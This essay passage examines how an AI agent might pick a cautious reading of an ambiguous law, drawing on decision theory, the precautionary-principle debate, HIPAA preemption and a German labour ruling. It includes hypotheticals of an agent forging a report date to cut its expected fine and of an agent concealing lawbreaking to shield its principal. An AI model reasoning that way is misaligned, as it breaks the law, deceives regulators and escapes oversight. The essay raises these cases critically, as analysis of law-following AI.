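Adding up weighted losses is only one of several methods, and some reasonable compromises can never win under it. Suppose the company could also delete the recordings after 45 days, with expected losses of 27 to itself, 24 to applicants and 5 to the developer. No other course dominates this one. Yet keeping the recordings for 60 days has a lower total when *w* is below 1.25, and deleting them after 25 days has a lower total when *w* is above 1.25. At exactly 1.25, those two courses tie at 57.5, while deleting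 after 45 days has a total of 62. Someone who wanted to minimize the largest loss to any single party would choose 45 days, because its largest loss is 27, compared with 30 for 60 days and 40 for 25 days.

A ranking is always possible once someone has chosen the weights and the method, but the readings do not determine either choice. The company, the developer or a legislature could make these choices. According to Lawfare, many legal rules already reflect a choice about who should gain and who should lose, for instance between consumers and corporations, and an agent that follows the law has to resolve the trade-offs somehow. Engineers make a similar choice when they write driving rules based partly on who would be liable for a collision.

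Whoever chooses could also fix the weights in advance or leave them to the agent's judgment. Anthropic's constitution describes the general trade-off. Clear rules make violations easier to identify and are harder to manipulate, but they can lead to poor outcomes in situations nobody foresaw. Judgment adapts better but is less predictable. Fixed weights would let an outsider check whether the agent had been as cautious as promised. An agent that sets its own weights case by case can justify either of the shorter storage periods after the fact.

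### Large unlikely penalties and small likely ones

Even when only one party can lose, it may be unclear which course of action is more cautious, because common ways of being careful can favour different courses. Suppose one course carries a 50% chance of a $10,000 fine and another a 1% chance of a $400,000 fine. The expected fines are $5,000 and $4,000, so a company that minimises its expected fine will choose the second course. A company that minimises its worst possible loss will choose the first.

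*Stochastic dominance* is a test of whether everyone who would rather lose less money than more would prefer one risk to another. In its simplest form, one risk dominates another if, for every amount, the chance of losing more than that amount is no higher, and for some amount it is lower. Here the chance of losing more than $5,000 is 50% with the small fine and 1% with the large one. But the chance of losing more than $50,000 is zero with the small fine and 1% with the large one, so neither risk dominates the other.

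A weaker test applies only to people who dislike risk. It compares what an insurer would pay on average for each of two risks under a policy with a deductible, the amount that the policyholder pays before the insurer covers the rest. If the insurer would pay no more on average for one risk than for the other, *whatever the deductible*, then everyone who dislikes risk will prefer the first or be indifferent. In symbols, the test compares the average of max(*L* − *d*, 0) for every deductible *d*, where *L* is the loss.

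With no deductible, the insurer would pay $5,000 on average for the small fine and $4,000 for the large one. With a $10,000 deductible, it would pay nothing for the small fine and an average of $3,900 (1% of $390,000) for the large one. The order switches at a deductible *d* of about $2,040, where 0.5 × (10,000 − *d*) equals 0.01 × (400,000 − *d*). Because the order switches, people who all dislike risk can still disagree about which fine is worse.

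Such people can disagree even when they have the same attitude to risk and differ only in wealth. Suppose two firm owners both measure how badly a loss hurts by how much it reduces the logarithm of their wealth, a standard assumption under which losing a tenth of one's money hurts rich and poor people equally. An owner with $10 million should risk the large fine, which would take 4% of that wealth. An owner with $500,000 should risk the small one, because the large fine would take 80%.

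The comparison also changes when a firm can pass losses on to others. A firm with only $50,000 cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $500 from the large penalty and $5,000 from the small one. If it considers only itself, it will risk the large penalty. Suppose the $400,000 is compensation for an injured person rather than a fine. The firm can pay at most $50,000, so the victim bears the other $350,000, or $3,500 on average. The firm's choice looks cautious only if the victim's loss is ignored. Insurance has a similar effect. If a policy covers the part of any penalty above $10,000, the firm expects to pay $5,000 for the small penalty and $100 for the large one.

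### Prison

Some penalties cannot be shifted to someone else. An insurer can pay a fine or a damages award where the law allows it, and an employer can repay an employee, but neither can serve the employee's prison sentence. If deleting the recordings could count as destroying evidence, the person who ordered the deletion might go to prison, but the company and its AI agent cannot.

A risk profile therefore needs a separate entry for each person's chance of imprisonment, which makes courses of action harder to compare. Suppose that deleting the recordings after 25 days exposes the head of recruitment to a 0.1% chance of a year in prison, while keeping them for 60 days exposes the company to an extra $20,000 in expected fines. To compare these risks, someone has to put a dollar value on a year of another person's liberty. One alternative is to rule out any course with a chance of prison, however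 small. Applied consistently, this would rule out much ordinary business, since even driving to a meeting carries some risk of a fatal accident and a prosecution.

Fear of prison restrains human agents because they would serve the sentence themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues think this matters most in government, where money damages often come out of public funds. If an AI agent takes over an official's work, that restraint disappears unless the principal could still be punished. The agent could even shield the principal from punishment by hiding its lawbreaking, so that the principal could truthfully deny knowing about it. The risk profile of such a course might show almost no loss to the principal, even though the conduct was criminal.

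### Whether the odds of enforcement should count

The fines for the recordings were calculated as if every breach led to a penalty. Since not every breach does, the expected sanction is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the conduct was unlawful and by the chance that someone detects and punishes it. Proponents of law-following AI object to including the chance of punishment. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an agent that counts it thinks like the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only as a way to predict what it will do to him.

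Minimising the expected sanction can favour a clear violation over a possible one. Suppose an agent has to submit a report and the deadline is unclear. If it submits the report today, there is a 60% chance that the report is late. The regulator would certainly notice a late report and fine the agent $1,000, so the expected sanction is $600. If the agent forges an earlier date, it certainly breaks the law, but there is only a 1% chance that anyone will find out. The fine would then be $20,000, so the expected sanction is $200. An agent that minimised the expected sanction would forge the date.

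Concealing a violation makes punishment less likely but does not make the conduct any less unlawful. An agent that is good at hiding evidence could make almost any violation look safe. One remedy is to have the agent estimate how a fair court would rule if it knew all the relevant facts, ignoring the chance that those facts will come to light. A similar rule forbids tax advisers from considering the odds of an audit.

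There is also a practical reason to leave enforcement odds out of the comparison. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that if the state can trust AI agents to follow the law, it can spend less on policing them and intrude less on citizens' privacy. Agents that counted enforcement odds would break the law more often when policing was lighter, and the state would have to police them again. Even then, conventional monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale, as Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents*.

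The argument for taking enforcement into account is that legal systems depend on some laxity. As Lawfare reports, people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Comprehensive automated monitoring of data protection rules could give force to provisions that regulators rarely apply, even where legislators never intended such aggressive enforcement. An agent that disregards enforcement might obey rules that everyone else, including the regulator, ignores.

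The two positions can be partly reconciled by asking why a penalty is unlikely. If a regulator knows about a practice and openly tolerates it, that tolerance is some evidence of what the law requires, and it would continue if all the facts came out. If a penalty is unlikely only because nobody will find out, the low odds are no evidence about the law. An agent could give weight to low odds that come from tolerance but not to those that come from secrecy. This would still leave hard cases, such as a regulator that would like to act but cannot afford to.

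Suppose the agent leaves out enforcement odds and penalties and ranks courses of action only by their chance of being unlawful. Deleting the recordings after 25 days has a 20% chance, keeping them for 60 days has a 30% chance and keeping them for a year has an 80% chance. Any two probabilities can be compared, so there is again a single scale from lax to strict, but it ranks actions rather than readings.

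Ranking actions only by their chance of being illegal treats grave and trivial breaches alike. Parking a van beside an ambiguous sign might have a 40% chance of being unlawful, while removing a safety guard from a factory machine has a 10% chance because an exemption probably applies. Removing the guard would then rank as the more cautious choice, even though a worker could lose a hand if the exemption does not apply. O'Keefe and colleagues reject this equal treatment, writing that it is much more important for AI agents to refrain from murder than from jaywalking.

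A natural fix is to multiply the chance that an action is illegal by the seriousness of the breach, while still ignoring the chance of getting caught. That seems better than either extreme, but someone has to grade how serious each breach is. The maximum penalties in statutes offer a ready-made but imperfect grading. Legislators sometimes set high penalties for offences that are hard to detect, so an agent that used those penalties would indirectly take the chance of getting caught into account.

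### When caution endangers someone else

In the law of war, a strictest reading can exist and still be dangerous to follow. Civilians are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. According to Lawfare, states often consider the scope of that exception "undefined and largely undefinable". Suppose a narrow reading of the exception covers only civilians who are firing weapons, and a wide reading also covers those carrying ammunition to the fighters. The narrow reading permits only some of the attacks that the wide one permits, so it is stricter. Holding fire complies with both.

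An autonomous weapon that follows the narrow reading will kill fewer civilians by mistake but, as in the workshop's example, soldiers who rely on it may die because of its caution. The workshop participants regarded both kinds of error as serious. Suppose, with invented figures, that over many engagements the narrow reading leads to 1 wrongful civilian death and 9 deaths among allied soldiers, and the wide reading to 6 and 2. Neither reading is better for both groups. The wide reading leads to fewer deaths in total, 8 rather than 10, but this makes it the better choice only if a soldier's death counts as much as a civilian's. If a civilian's death counts as 1.5 times as bad, the narrow reading is better.

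Set inclusion leaves out the soldiers' losses because it compares only what each reading allows the weapon to do. Not firing breaks no rule about targets, so it appears perfectly cautious. Likewise, deleting a recording at once satisfies every reading that only sets a maximum storage time, even if the applicant needed the recording to prove discrimination.

The law of war's principle of proportionality does require attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. But Lawfare cites a German statement that "no abstract calculations" of this kind are possible. Commanders can judge each situation as it arises, whereas a weapon's designers have to settle at least part of the comparison beforehand, in software that will apply it to engagements they have never seen.

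## Decision theory on caution without a complete ranking

Environmental regulators have long faced a problem like the weapon designers', because protecting people from one danger often exposes them to another. Their best-known guide is the *precautionary principle*, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. Philosophers disagree about whether such a principle can work as a rule for choosing between actions. Their dispute bears on the advice to take the strictest reading, which is also a rule of caution.

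Some versions of the precautionary principle require very little. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) notes that this is close to a truism, since no reasonable rule would demand full certainty first. Other versions require much more, such as avoiding every activity that threatens health, safety or the environment, however unlikely the harm or costly the alternative.

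The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the precautionary principle is incoherent in its strongest forms, because the alternatives to a risky action carry risks too. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates the argument with greenhouse gases. If governments don't cut emissions, climate change will probably contribute to many deaths by the end of the century. If they do, the economic changes may reduce the well-being of many people. The strong principle therefore forbids both cutting emissions and not cutting them. The same problem arises with the interview recordings when all four readings are defensible, because every storage time breaches at least one.

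One response is to adjust the principle until it permits something. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel requires that a version of the principle never recommend against its own precautions. He would therefore count a threat only if the evidence for it reaches a certain standard, and would choose the lowest standard that gives consistent advice. A company could likewise ignore readings with a 20% or lower chance of prevailing. A and C would then drop out, and B and D together would allow storage for 20 to 60 days. But the company would have chosen that cutoff only because it needed an answer.

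### Peterson's two theorems

Sunstein's argument does not refute more moderate versions of the precautionary principle. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson tried to show that these also fail. Peterson considered decision-makers who can say which outcomes are worse and which are more likely, without putting numbers on either. Some outcomes are "fatal", meaning bad enough to call for precaution. Peterson proved two theorems, each showing that a precautionary rule contradicts other conditions that rational preferences seem to meet.

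One theorem about the severity of disasters shows that a precautionary rule conflicts with *covariance*, the condition that a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible, other things being equal. Under the rule, an act that is less likely than another to have a fatal outcome ranks above it, and acts equally likely to have one rank equal. Peterson also assumed that people can rank all acts and that they respect dominance, but Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves the conflict without either assumption.

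Suppose a factory can store a toxic chemical in a tank on a hill or in one beside a river. The figures are invented.

| | Normal conditions (75%) | Flood (20%) | Earthquake (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill tank | No deaths | 10 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| River tank | No deaths | 1,000 deaths | 10 deaths |

Each tank has a 25% chance of killing people, so the precautionary rule ranks them equal. Swapping the river tank's results for a flood and an earthquake makes the worse disaster less likely and the milder one more likely, so by covariance the swap is an improvement. But the swapped results are those of the hill tank. The hill tank is therefore both equal to the river tank and better than it, which is a contradiction.

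The rule goes wrong because it asks only whether people die and not how many. A defender can drop the part about equal chances, as Stewart acknowledges. Peterson's other theorem doesn't depend on it. It shows that the following four conditions, which Peterson (2007) restates in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, cannot all hold:

- *Precaution:* if one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, and the two fatal outcomes are equally bad, prefer the other act. In the weakest version, this applies only if neither fatal outcome is negligibly unlikely and one is *sufficiently* more likely than the other.
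- *Dominance:* prefer an act that turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, and better in at least one case.
- *Total order:* any two acts can be compared, and the comparisons are transitive, so an act preferred to a second is also preferred to anything the second is preferred to.
- *The Archimedean condition:* if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.

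The Archimedean condition is the least familiar. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates it with a gamble that has a 25% chance each of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the gain of 10 to the gain of 5 makes the gamble worse. Moving ten points from the loss of 10 to the loss of 5 then brings its average value back to zero.

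Stefánsson proves a stronger version of the theorem, which drops dominance and requires only that some extra benefit can *at least* make up for some extra chance of disaster. Its proof shows most clearly where the conflict lies. Suppose that "sufficiently more likely" means more likely by at least five percentage points, and that a drug company has six plans to choose from. Each plan after the first adds one point to the previous plan's chance of a deadly accident, and enough extra benefit to patients to make up for it.

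| Plan | Chance of disaster | Compared with the previous plan | Compared with plan 0 under precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | – |
| 1 | 2% | At least as good | No verdict |
| 2 | 3% | At least as good | No verdict |
| 3 | 4% | At least as good | No verdict |
| 4 | 5% | At least as good | No verdict |
| 5 | 6% | At least as good | Worse |

Each plan is at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity plan 5 is at least as good as plan 0. But plan 5 is five percentage points more likely to end in disaster, so it is worse under precaution. The proof also assumes that one can keep raising the chance of disaster until the difference is large enough, an assumption that Stefánsson considers harmless.

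A defender might replace the required difference with a fixed ceiling, so that any chance of disaster below the ceiling is acceptable. This avoids the circle, but small risks can then add up. If a regulator approves chemicals one at a time, each with an acceptable risk, their combined risk may exceed the ceiling even if they don't interact. Stefánsson concludes that the regulator would have to consider every chemical that anyone might ever propose at once, which is impossible. An AI agent allowed to take any legal risk below 1% would have the same problem. If it made twenty independent decisions in a day, each with a 0.9% chance of being a serious crime, the chance of at least one crime would be about one in six.

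### Does the theorem beg the question?

Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but rejects some of the premises, mainly the Archimedean condition. Peterson describes the idea behind the precautionary principle as the belief that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if the potential benefit is enormous. Someone who believes this denies that ordinary benefits can make up for a greater chance of disaster. The theorem therefore shows that they are inconsistent only if we assume a trade-off they reject. Boyer-Kassem adds that the condition treats all outcomes as comparable, including an economic gain in one place and a loss of lives in another.

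In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson replies that each objection can be answered. Peterson grants that the intuition behind the Archimedean condition conflicts with the principle, but suggests extending the theorem to incomparable outcomes with a new rule. Under this rule, an agent who may choose one of two incomparable options may also choose the other. Peterson calls the rule controversial and offers it only to show that such an extension might be possible.

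Boyer-Kassem's rejoinder, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), argues that the theorem shows only where precaution departs from cost–benefit analysis. Someone who holds the principle is then "just being inconsistent with something she does not adhere to". Rationality alone doesn't settle whether to accept the Archimedean condition, which depends on how one values different outcomes.

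Boyer-Kassem seems right about this. A contradiction among four conditions shows that at least one must be rejected, but not which. Giving up the Archimedean condition is hard to justify, though, because, as Stefánsson points out, most defenders of the principle accept some trade-offs to avoid being absolutists. Many people who have heard warnings that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe still support research on it, for the sake of fewer road deaths and better medical diagnoses. Anyone who accepts such trade-offs in even a few cases accepts something close to the condition.

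Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's weakest precaution condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose a repair team can stop a leak at a nuclear plant in two ways. The first would kill the team in any of five situations, each with an 8% chance, and the second would kill it in one situation with a 20% chance. The condition favours the first method because 8% is less than 20%, although the first method's total risk is 40%. If someone describes the five situations as one, the condition favours the second method. Stefánsson replies that well-established decision theories can also depend on how people divide up the possibilities, and restricts the condition to cases with one clear fatal outcome per act.

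This weakness matters a great deal for legal readings. If an agent looked only at the most likely reading that a course of action would breach, it could make the course look safer by splitting that reading into several less likely ones, as C could be split according to when its year begins.

### What Stewart proves

Peterson assumed a complete ranking of acts, which many defenders of precaution say nobody has. Stewart drops this assumption and starts from a *choice function*, a rule that picks out the acceptable options from any list and always accepts at least one. Two options may both be acceptable because they are equally good or because nobody can compare them. Some likelihoods may also be impossible to compare.

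The Archimedean condition also becomes much weaker. It requires only that the riskier option be acceptable in at least one pair of options. The two options must have the same possible outcomes, of which exactly one is catastrophic and none is negligibly unlikely, and the riskier option must be sufficiently more likely to lead to the catastrophe. Precaution makes that option unacceptable, so the two conditions contradict each other.

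The proof is only a few lines long because the conflict is nearly explicit in its conditions. A rule that never allows a certain kind of risk is inconsistent with allowing it once. Stewart adds that gaps in the ranking do not remove the conflict, so a defender of precaution can no longer say that Peterson's theorem fails merely because lives and money are incomparable. But an absolutist can still refuse to allow the one exception, and Stewart doesn't claim that defenders have no replies.

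### Best options and undominated options

If the ranking has gaps, there may be no best option. The economist Amartya Sen calls an option *best* if it is at least as good as every alternative, and *maximal* if no alternative is better. In an old story, a donkey stands between two haystacks, cannot decide which is better, and starves. If the haystacks are incomparable, neither is best, but both are maximal. Eating either is better than starving, so the lack of a best option is no reason to do nothing.

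A strictest reading corresponds to a best option, and none of the four storage readings is strictest. But A, C and D, unlike B, are undominated, meaning no reading on the list is stricter. So one could replace the usual advice with "never follow a reading if a stricter one is defensible". A company can always follow this rule, because a finite list has at least one undominated reading. But the rule no longer guarantees safety, since a company that follows A may still breach D.

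Requiring only that an option be undominated can also allow too much. Stewart describes three options, X, Y and Z, and two reasonable ways to rank them. One puts X first, Y second and Z last, and the other reverses the order. Y is undominated, because neither X nor Z beats it on both rankings. But Y is not first on either, so a person who accepts only options that are best on some reasonable ranking would reject it. Peterson's suggested rule would allow Y, because X is allowed and Y is incomparable with X. Likewise, nothing dominated the 45-day storage period, but no weight on the applicants' losses made it best.

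The same idea can help when lawyers disagree about probabilities. Suppose all the company's lawyers give reading A a 10% chance of prevailing, but their estimates for C run from 10% to 70%. The company counts only its own expected losses. The fine is still $50,000, settlements after early deletion still cost $30,000, and a year's storage still costs $10,000. The company can also pay $38,000, all costs included, to get a court ruling before day 20 and comply with it. The table gives expected losses in thousands of dollars.

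| Course of action | If C has a 10% chance | If C has a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Delete after 25 days | 35 | 65 |
| Keep for 60 days | 10 | 40 |
| Keep for a year | 55 | 25 |
| Get a ruling | 38 | 38 |

A company that follows *maximin*, which compares courses only by their worst cases, will get the ruling, because it never costs more than 38. Another cautious rule, *minimax regret*, compares each course with the best one on each estimate. It favours keeping the recordings for 60 days, which could cost at most 15 more than the best course, whereas getting the ruling could cost 28 more. Writers have proposed each rule as the exact meaning of the precautionary principle, but *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle?* points out that the two can conflict.

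Stewart suggests weighing trade-offs first and applying caution second. The first step, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, keeps only courses that are best on at least one reasonable estimate. Keeping the recordings for 60 days is best if C's chance is below 55%, and keeping them for a year is best if it is above. Getting a ruling is never best, even at 55%, where the other two courses each have an expected loss of 32.5. The second step picks the remaining course with the least bad worst case, which is 60 days. Paul Bartha and colleagues reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then weighing trade-offs. Stewart expects strong supporters of precaution to prefer this. The order matters most when avoiding a small chance of disaster would mean giving up a lot.

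### Telling a gap from a tie

When neither of two options is better than the other, they may be equally good or incomparable. The *small-improvement test* can tell these cases apart. Suppose X+ is slightly better than X. If X and Y are equally good, X+ must also be better than Y, just as adding a gram to one of two equal weights makes it heavier than the other. So if X+ is not better than Y, X and Y are not equally good.

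Suppose reading A of a law requires deletion within 30 days, and reading C requires storage for at least a year. A reading that requires deletion within 29 days is stricter than A. If A and C were equally strict, it would also be stricter than C, but it isn't, because it permits deletion on day 10, which C forbids. A and C are therefore incomparable, not equally strict, and it would be a mistake to toss a coin between them on the ground that they demand equal caution.

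The test is less conclusive for courses of action. Suppose a manager can't say whether deleting recordings after 25 days is better overall than keeping them for 60, and still can't say after the cost of the shorter period falls by $100. There may be no fact about which is better, there may be a fact the manager doesn't know, or "better overall" may be too vague to settle such close cases. Ignorance can't explain the lack of a ranking under set inclusion, because one can check which storage times each reading permits.

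Even when two options can't be ranked, other options of the same kinds may be comparable. Stefánsson imagines scoring a life from 1 to 10 for pleasure and for freedom. There may be no answer to whether a life with 4 units of pleasure and 6 of freedom is better than one with 6 and 4. But a life with 10 units of pleasure and 2 of freedom may be at least as good as one with 2 and 3. Similarly, a lawyer who can't rank two serious breaches of different laws may be sure that destroying evidence is worse than filing a form a day late.

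### The money pump

The main argument against leaving gaps in one's preferences is that the gaps can cost money. Philosophers first used such *money-pump* arguments against preferences that go in a circle. The drug company's manager, for example, might move from plan 0 to plan 5 one step at a time, pay to return to plan 0 because of its lower risk, and start again.

A money pump works differently when the ranking has gaps. Suppose the recruiting company plans to delete its recordings after 25 days. It regards a 60-day policy as incomparable, so it may switch, and it does. The next month it considers switching back, but its software supplier now charges $1,000 for the change. The 25-day policy with the fee is also incomparable with the 60-day policy, so the company may pay, and it does. It ends up with its original policy and $1,000 less. Each step was permissible, but the result is worse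 than never switching.

One reply is that nothing forces the company to make these switches. Someone with circular preferences prefers each trade, while someone with gaps in their preferences is only allowed to make it. Defenders of complete preferences answer that a sound theory of rational choice shouldn't allow a series of steps that leads to a plainly worse result.

Another reply is to add a rule against choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. The company turned down the 25-day policy without a fee, so it may not accept the same policy with one. This rule blocks the money pump without requiring a complete ranking. Critics object that it makes the right choice depend on the past. Two companies with the same 60-day policy and the same offer would have to act differently because one of them used to have a 25-day policy. This is not so unusual, since people often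 treat earlier choices as reasons not to waste effort.

The company could also compare whole plans before it starts. It would reject "switch and then pay to switch back" because that plan is worse than "never switch". This requires the company to foresee the later offer and stick to its plan when the offer comes. The money pump seems to show that an agent with gaps in its preferences needs a memory or a plan, but it doesn't show that the agent must fill the gaps.

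### Applying these results to the law

Peterson's theorems don't undermine the ranking of readings by what they permit, since set inclusion uses no likelihoods or trade-offs. It also can't produce a cycle, because a smaller permitted set can't contain a larger one. An agent that prefers the stricter of two readings whenever one is stricter is coherent, but often neither reading is stricter. Sen's distinction and the small-improvement test apply directly, since they need only a partial order.

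The theorem about severity does apply to an agent that ranks actions only by their chance of being unlawful and treats equal chances as ties. Such an agent would be indifferent between the two tanks even if one death were a more serious crime than the other. Grading breaches by seriousness avoids the contradiction, which is a further reason to do it.

The theorem about trade-offs applies to an agent with two instructions that both sound sensible. One requires it to reject any course that is substantially more likely to involve a grave breach, and the other lets it accept a slightly greater risk for a good enough reason. Like the drug company, the agent could go from a safe course to a dangerous one by steps that each seem justified. But the result depends on assumptions that often don't hold in law. Someone must decide which breaches count as grave and compare the likelihoods of different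 readings, which is hard when no court is likely to hear the question. And where the law allows no exceptions, as with the international ban on torture, an agent can coherently refuse every trade-off.

The money pump applies to storage policies, which a company can change and change back, but not to recordings it has already deleted. A worse problem is that a company could choose a different undominated reading for each recording. It could rely on A to delete the interviews that make its managers look biased, and on C to keep the flattering ones for years. The company would lose nothing by doing this, and it would not break the rule against choosing something worse than an option already turned down. Requiring one policy for all recordings, fixed before the interviews take place, would prevent this. That requirement is justified by fairness to the applicants, which no ranking of readings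 by strictness takes into account.

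## How statutes and courts decide which rule is stricter or milder

Some laws require courts and officials to decide which of two rules is stricter or milder. American hospitals must follow state privacy laws that are "more stringent" than the federal rules. When a criminal law has changed since the crime, European courts generally have to sentence the offender under the milder version. German employers may generally depart from a collective agreement, the contract a trade union negotiates for its members, only on terms that favour the worker. A judge applying one of these laws has to decide the case even if each rule permits something the other forbids.

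The content of the rules in such cases is usually known, whereas an agent facing an unsettled statute compares rival readings of a single rule. The ranking problem is much the same, though, and legislators and judges have had to find ways to deal with it.

### Strictness from the patient's side

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to federal rules on what hospitals, doctors and health insurers may do with patients' information. States already had medical privacy laws. Congress made the federal rules a minimum, so states could still give patients more protection.

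Two definitions put this policy into practice. Their current text is in *Preemption of State Law* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. A state law is *contrary* to a federal rule if a hospital could not comply with both, or if the state law is an obstacle to the purposes of the federal one. The federal rule normally overrides a contrary state law. But if the state law concerns the privacy of health information and is *more stringent* than the federal rule, the state law applies instead. A state law is more stringent if it meets any one of six criteria.

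| Matter | The state law is more stringent if it |
|---|---|
| Use and disclosure of information | restricts a use or disclosure that the federal rules permit |
| Patients' rights to see and amend their records | gives greater rights |
| What patients learn about disclosures, rights and remedies | gives them more information |
| Patients' written permission | narrows its scope or duration, adds protections or reduces the pressure to sign |
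| Record-keeping and accounting for disclosures | requires more detailed records or a longer period |
| Anything else | gives the patient greater privacy protection |

The criterion on use and disclosure resembles the comparison of permitted sets, since the stricter law forbids something that a hospital could otherwise do. But it has an exception for disclosures to patients themselves, so a state law that stopped hospitals from showing patients their own records would not count as more stringent, even though it would leave hospitals with fewer options. The other criteria also measure strictness from the patient's side. Greater access rights, for instance, burden the hospital only because they benefit the patient.

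On record-keeping, a longer period counts as stricter, whereas the six-month reading of the recruitment statute is stricter than the twelve-month one. A longer period is stricter here because a hospital's log of disclosures lets patients find out who has seen their information, so keeping the log serves them. If an employer applied this criterion to interview recordings, reading C would be the strictest, because it requires storage for at least a year. Under the criterion of greater privacy protection, the employer would probably choose A, which requires deletion within 30 days. Both criteria consider the applicant's side, so strictness depends on which of a person's interests counts as well as on whose interests count.

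Since any one criterion is enough, two laws can each be more stringent than the other. Suppose the federal rule required hospitals to log the date and recipient of every disclosure and keep the log for six years, while a state law required only the dates, but for ten years. The state law would be more stringent than the federal rule because its log must be kept longer. By the same test, the federal rule would be more stringent than the state law because its log is more detailed. Two different items cannot each rank above the other in a partial order, so "more stringent" is not an order. A company could not use this definition to find the strictest of fifty state laws.

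HIPAA avoids the difficulty in two ways. The regulation tests only whether the state law is more stringent than the federal rule, never the reverse. And the test applies only if the laws are contrary. They are not in this example, because a hospital can keep the recipients' names for six years and the dates for ten. The US health department, HHS, confirmed in the Federal Register of December 2000 that when there is no conflict "both laws can, and must, be complied with". Doing only what every reading permits is therefore a legal duty in such cases, which leaves far fewer pairs of laws to rank.

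Some commenters on the proposed rules thought that the definition would save too many state laws that did little for privacy. They suggested asking which law was "most protective of the individual's privacy". HHS had considered that test and rejected it because it would not give enough guidance. Yet in the same document HHS said that the effect of the statute was to let the law most protective of privacy control. It accepted the phrase as a description of the goal, but not as a test that a hospital's lawyers could apply. With the six criteria, the lawyers at least know what to look at, whereas under "most protective" they would have to judge whether, say, a longer log makes up for a weaker consent form.

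The criteria also give little help when the patient is a child. State laws differ widely on whether parents may see a teenager's medical records. Some commenters wanted federal law to override any state law that protected minors' privacy less than the federal rules did, as it would for adults. HHS refused to rank these laws, and the federal rule deferred to the state where it had explicitly authorised disclosure to parents, prohibited it or left it to the doctor. Judging strictness from the patient's side does not settle who speaks for the patient. A parent usually speaks for a child's interests, but a sixteen-year-old who has sought treatment in confidence may have an interest in keeping it from that parent.

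Ranking laws by how well they protect a patient's privacy leaves out other people's interests. One commenter cited a 1999 report by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, which found that Minnesota's stringent confidentiality laws had halted the collection of data comparing the quality of health care. Others feared that strict state laws would make it harder to recruit patients for clinical trials. HHS replied that Congress had already chosen to put the patient's privacy first. But state laws on reporting disease, child abuse, births and deaths remain in force even if they are contrary to the federal rules and protect privacy less. The Secretary of Health can also keep a state law in force if it serves a compelling public health need that justifies the intrusion into privacy. The ranking by stringency therefore applies only where legislators decided that the patient's privacy should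 come first.

### Provisions, packages and whole laws

Anyone comparing two laws must first decide how much of each to compare. HHS raised this question in its proposed rules (Federal Register, 1999) and concluded that the statute called for comparing state and federal requirements that address the same subject. A requirement with no counterpart takes effect without a comparison. The department foresaw that several state requirements might together conflict with one federal requirement even if none did alone, and it asked the public for examples.

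Hawaii's Lieutenant Governor's office asked for a blanket exemption from the federal rules on the ground that the state's new comprehensive health privacy law was more stringent as a whole. HHS refused, as recorded in *HIPAA Regulations*, the law firm Bricker Graydon's compilation of the rules and the department's replies. HHS explained that the statute required a comparison provision by provision. It also considered comparing whole laws impractical, because it would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to decide where to stop adding provisions to either side of the comparison.

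Hawaii had suggested giving special weight to the severity of its penalties. The 1999 proposal included penalties among its criteria for stringency, but HHS dropped that criterion from the final rule as unnecessary and confusing. HIPAA provides only for fines and imprisonment, and a state can add its own, so the penalties would rarely conflict. A state law that let patients sue would not conflict with the federal penalties either. The final definition therefore leaves out the size of the sanction, which a company comparing its own risks might well consider first.

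The provision-by-provision method makes each comparison easier, but the combined result can be stricter than any law a legislature enacted. For example, a hospital may have to follow its state's consent rule, the federal rule on access and the state's rule on logs. The requirements water marking that Gordon and Breaux describe can have the same effect. Congress probably wanted this result where it set a minimum level of protection. The result is harder to defend when the provisions are part of a bargain, because taking the best term from each of two bargains produces a deal that nobody agreed to.

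In German labour law, a collective agreement binds the members of the union that signed it and their employer. Under the *favourability principle*, an individual contract may replace the agreement's terms with terms that are better for the worker. The Bundesarbeitsgericht (2018), Germany's Federal Labour Court, held in its ruling 5 AZR 551/17 that courts must decide which terms are better by comparing *subject groups*, meaning clauses that are closely connected in substance. Courts may not compare single clauses or the two sets of terms as a whole.

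The case concerned a service technician who had worked for the same employer and its predecessors since 1986. His 1991 contract incorporated the collective agreements of the telephone company that became Deutsche Telekom. In 2007 his job passed to another company, which signed its own agreements with his union, ver.di. The new agreements bound him as a union member, but the old Telekom terms, as they stood in June 2007, still applied wherever they were more favourable to him.

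The old terms gave him Christmas Eve and New Year's Eve off with pay, or time off later if he had to work. They also counted 4.19 minutes of every working hour, about 7%, as paid rest. The new terms gave him neither, but paid a supplement for work on those two days, 50% from noon and 100% from six in the evening. He claimed time off for eight such days between 2012 and 2015, and 28,735 minutes (about 479 hours) of rest.

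The outcome depended on how the court grouped the clauses. A regional labour court had treated the days before the holidays as a separate subject, found the old terms better on it, and granted the technician the time off for 2014 and 2015. The Bundesarbeitsgericht put the same clauses into a larger group covering working time and pay. It reasoned that a paid day off is a kind of pay, and that a paid rest break shortens the working day without cutting the wage. Nobody can tell whether shorter hours are better without knowing how they affect wages. Within the larger group the old terms were no longer clearly better, because the technician had to work longer under the new agreements but earned considerably more in every year of the dispute than he would have under the old ones. The court called the old terms "ambivalent" and dismissed the whole claim.

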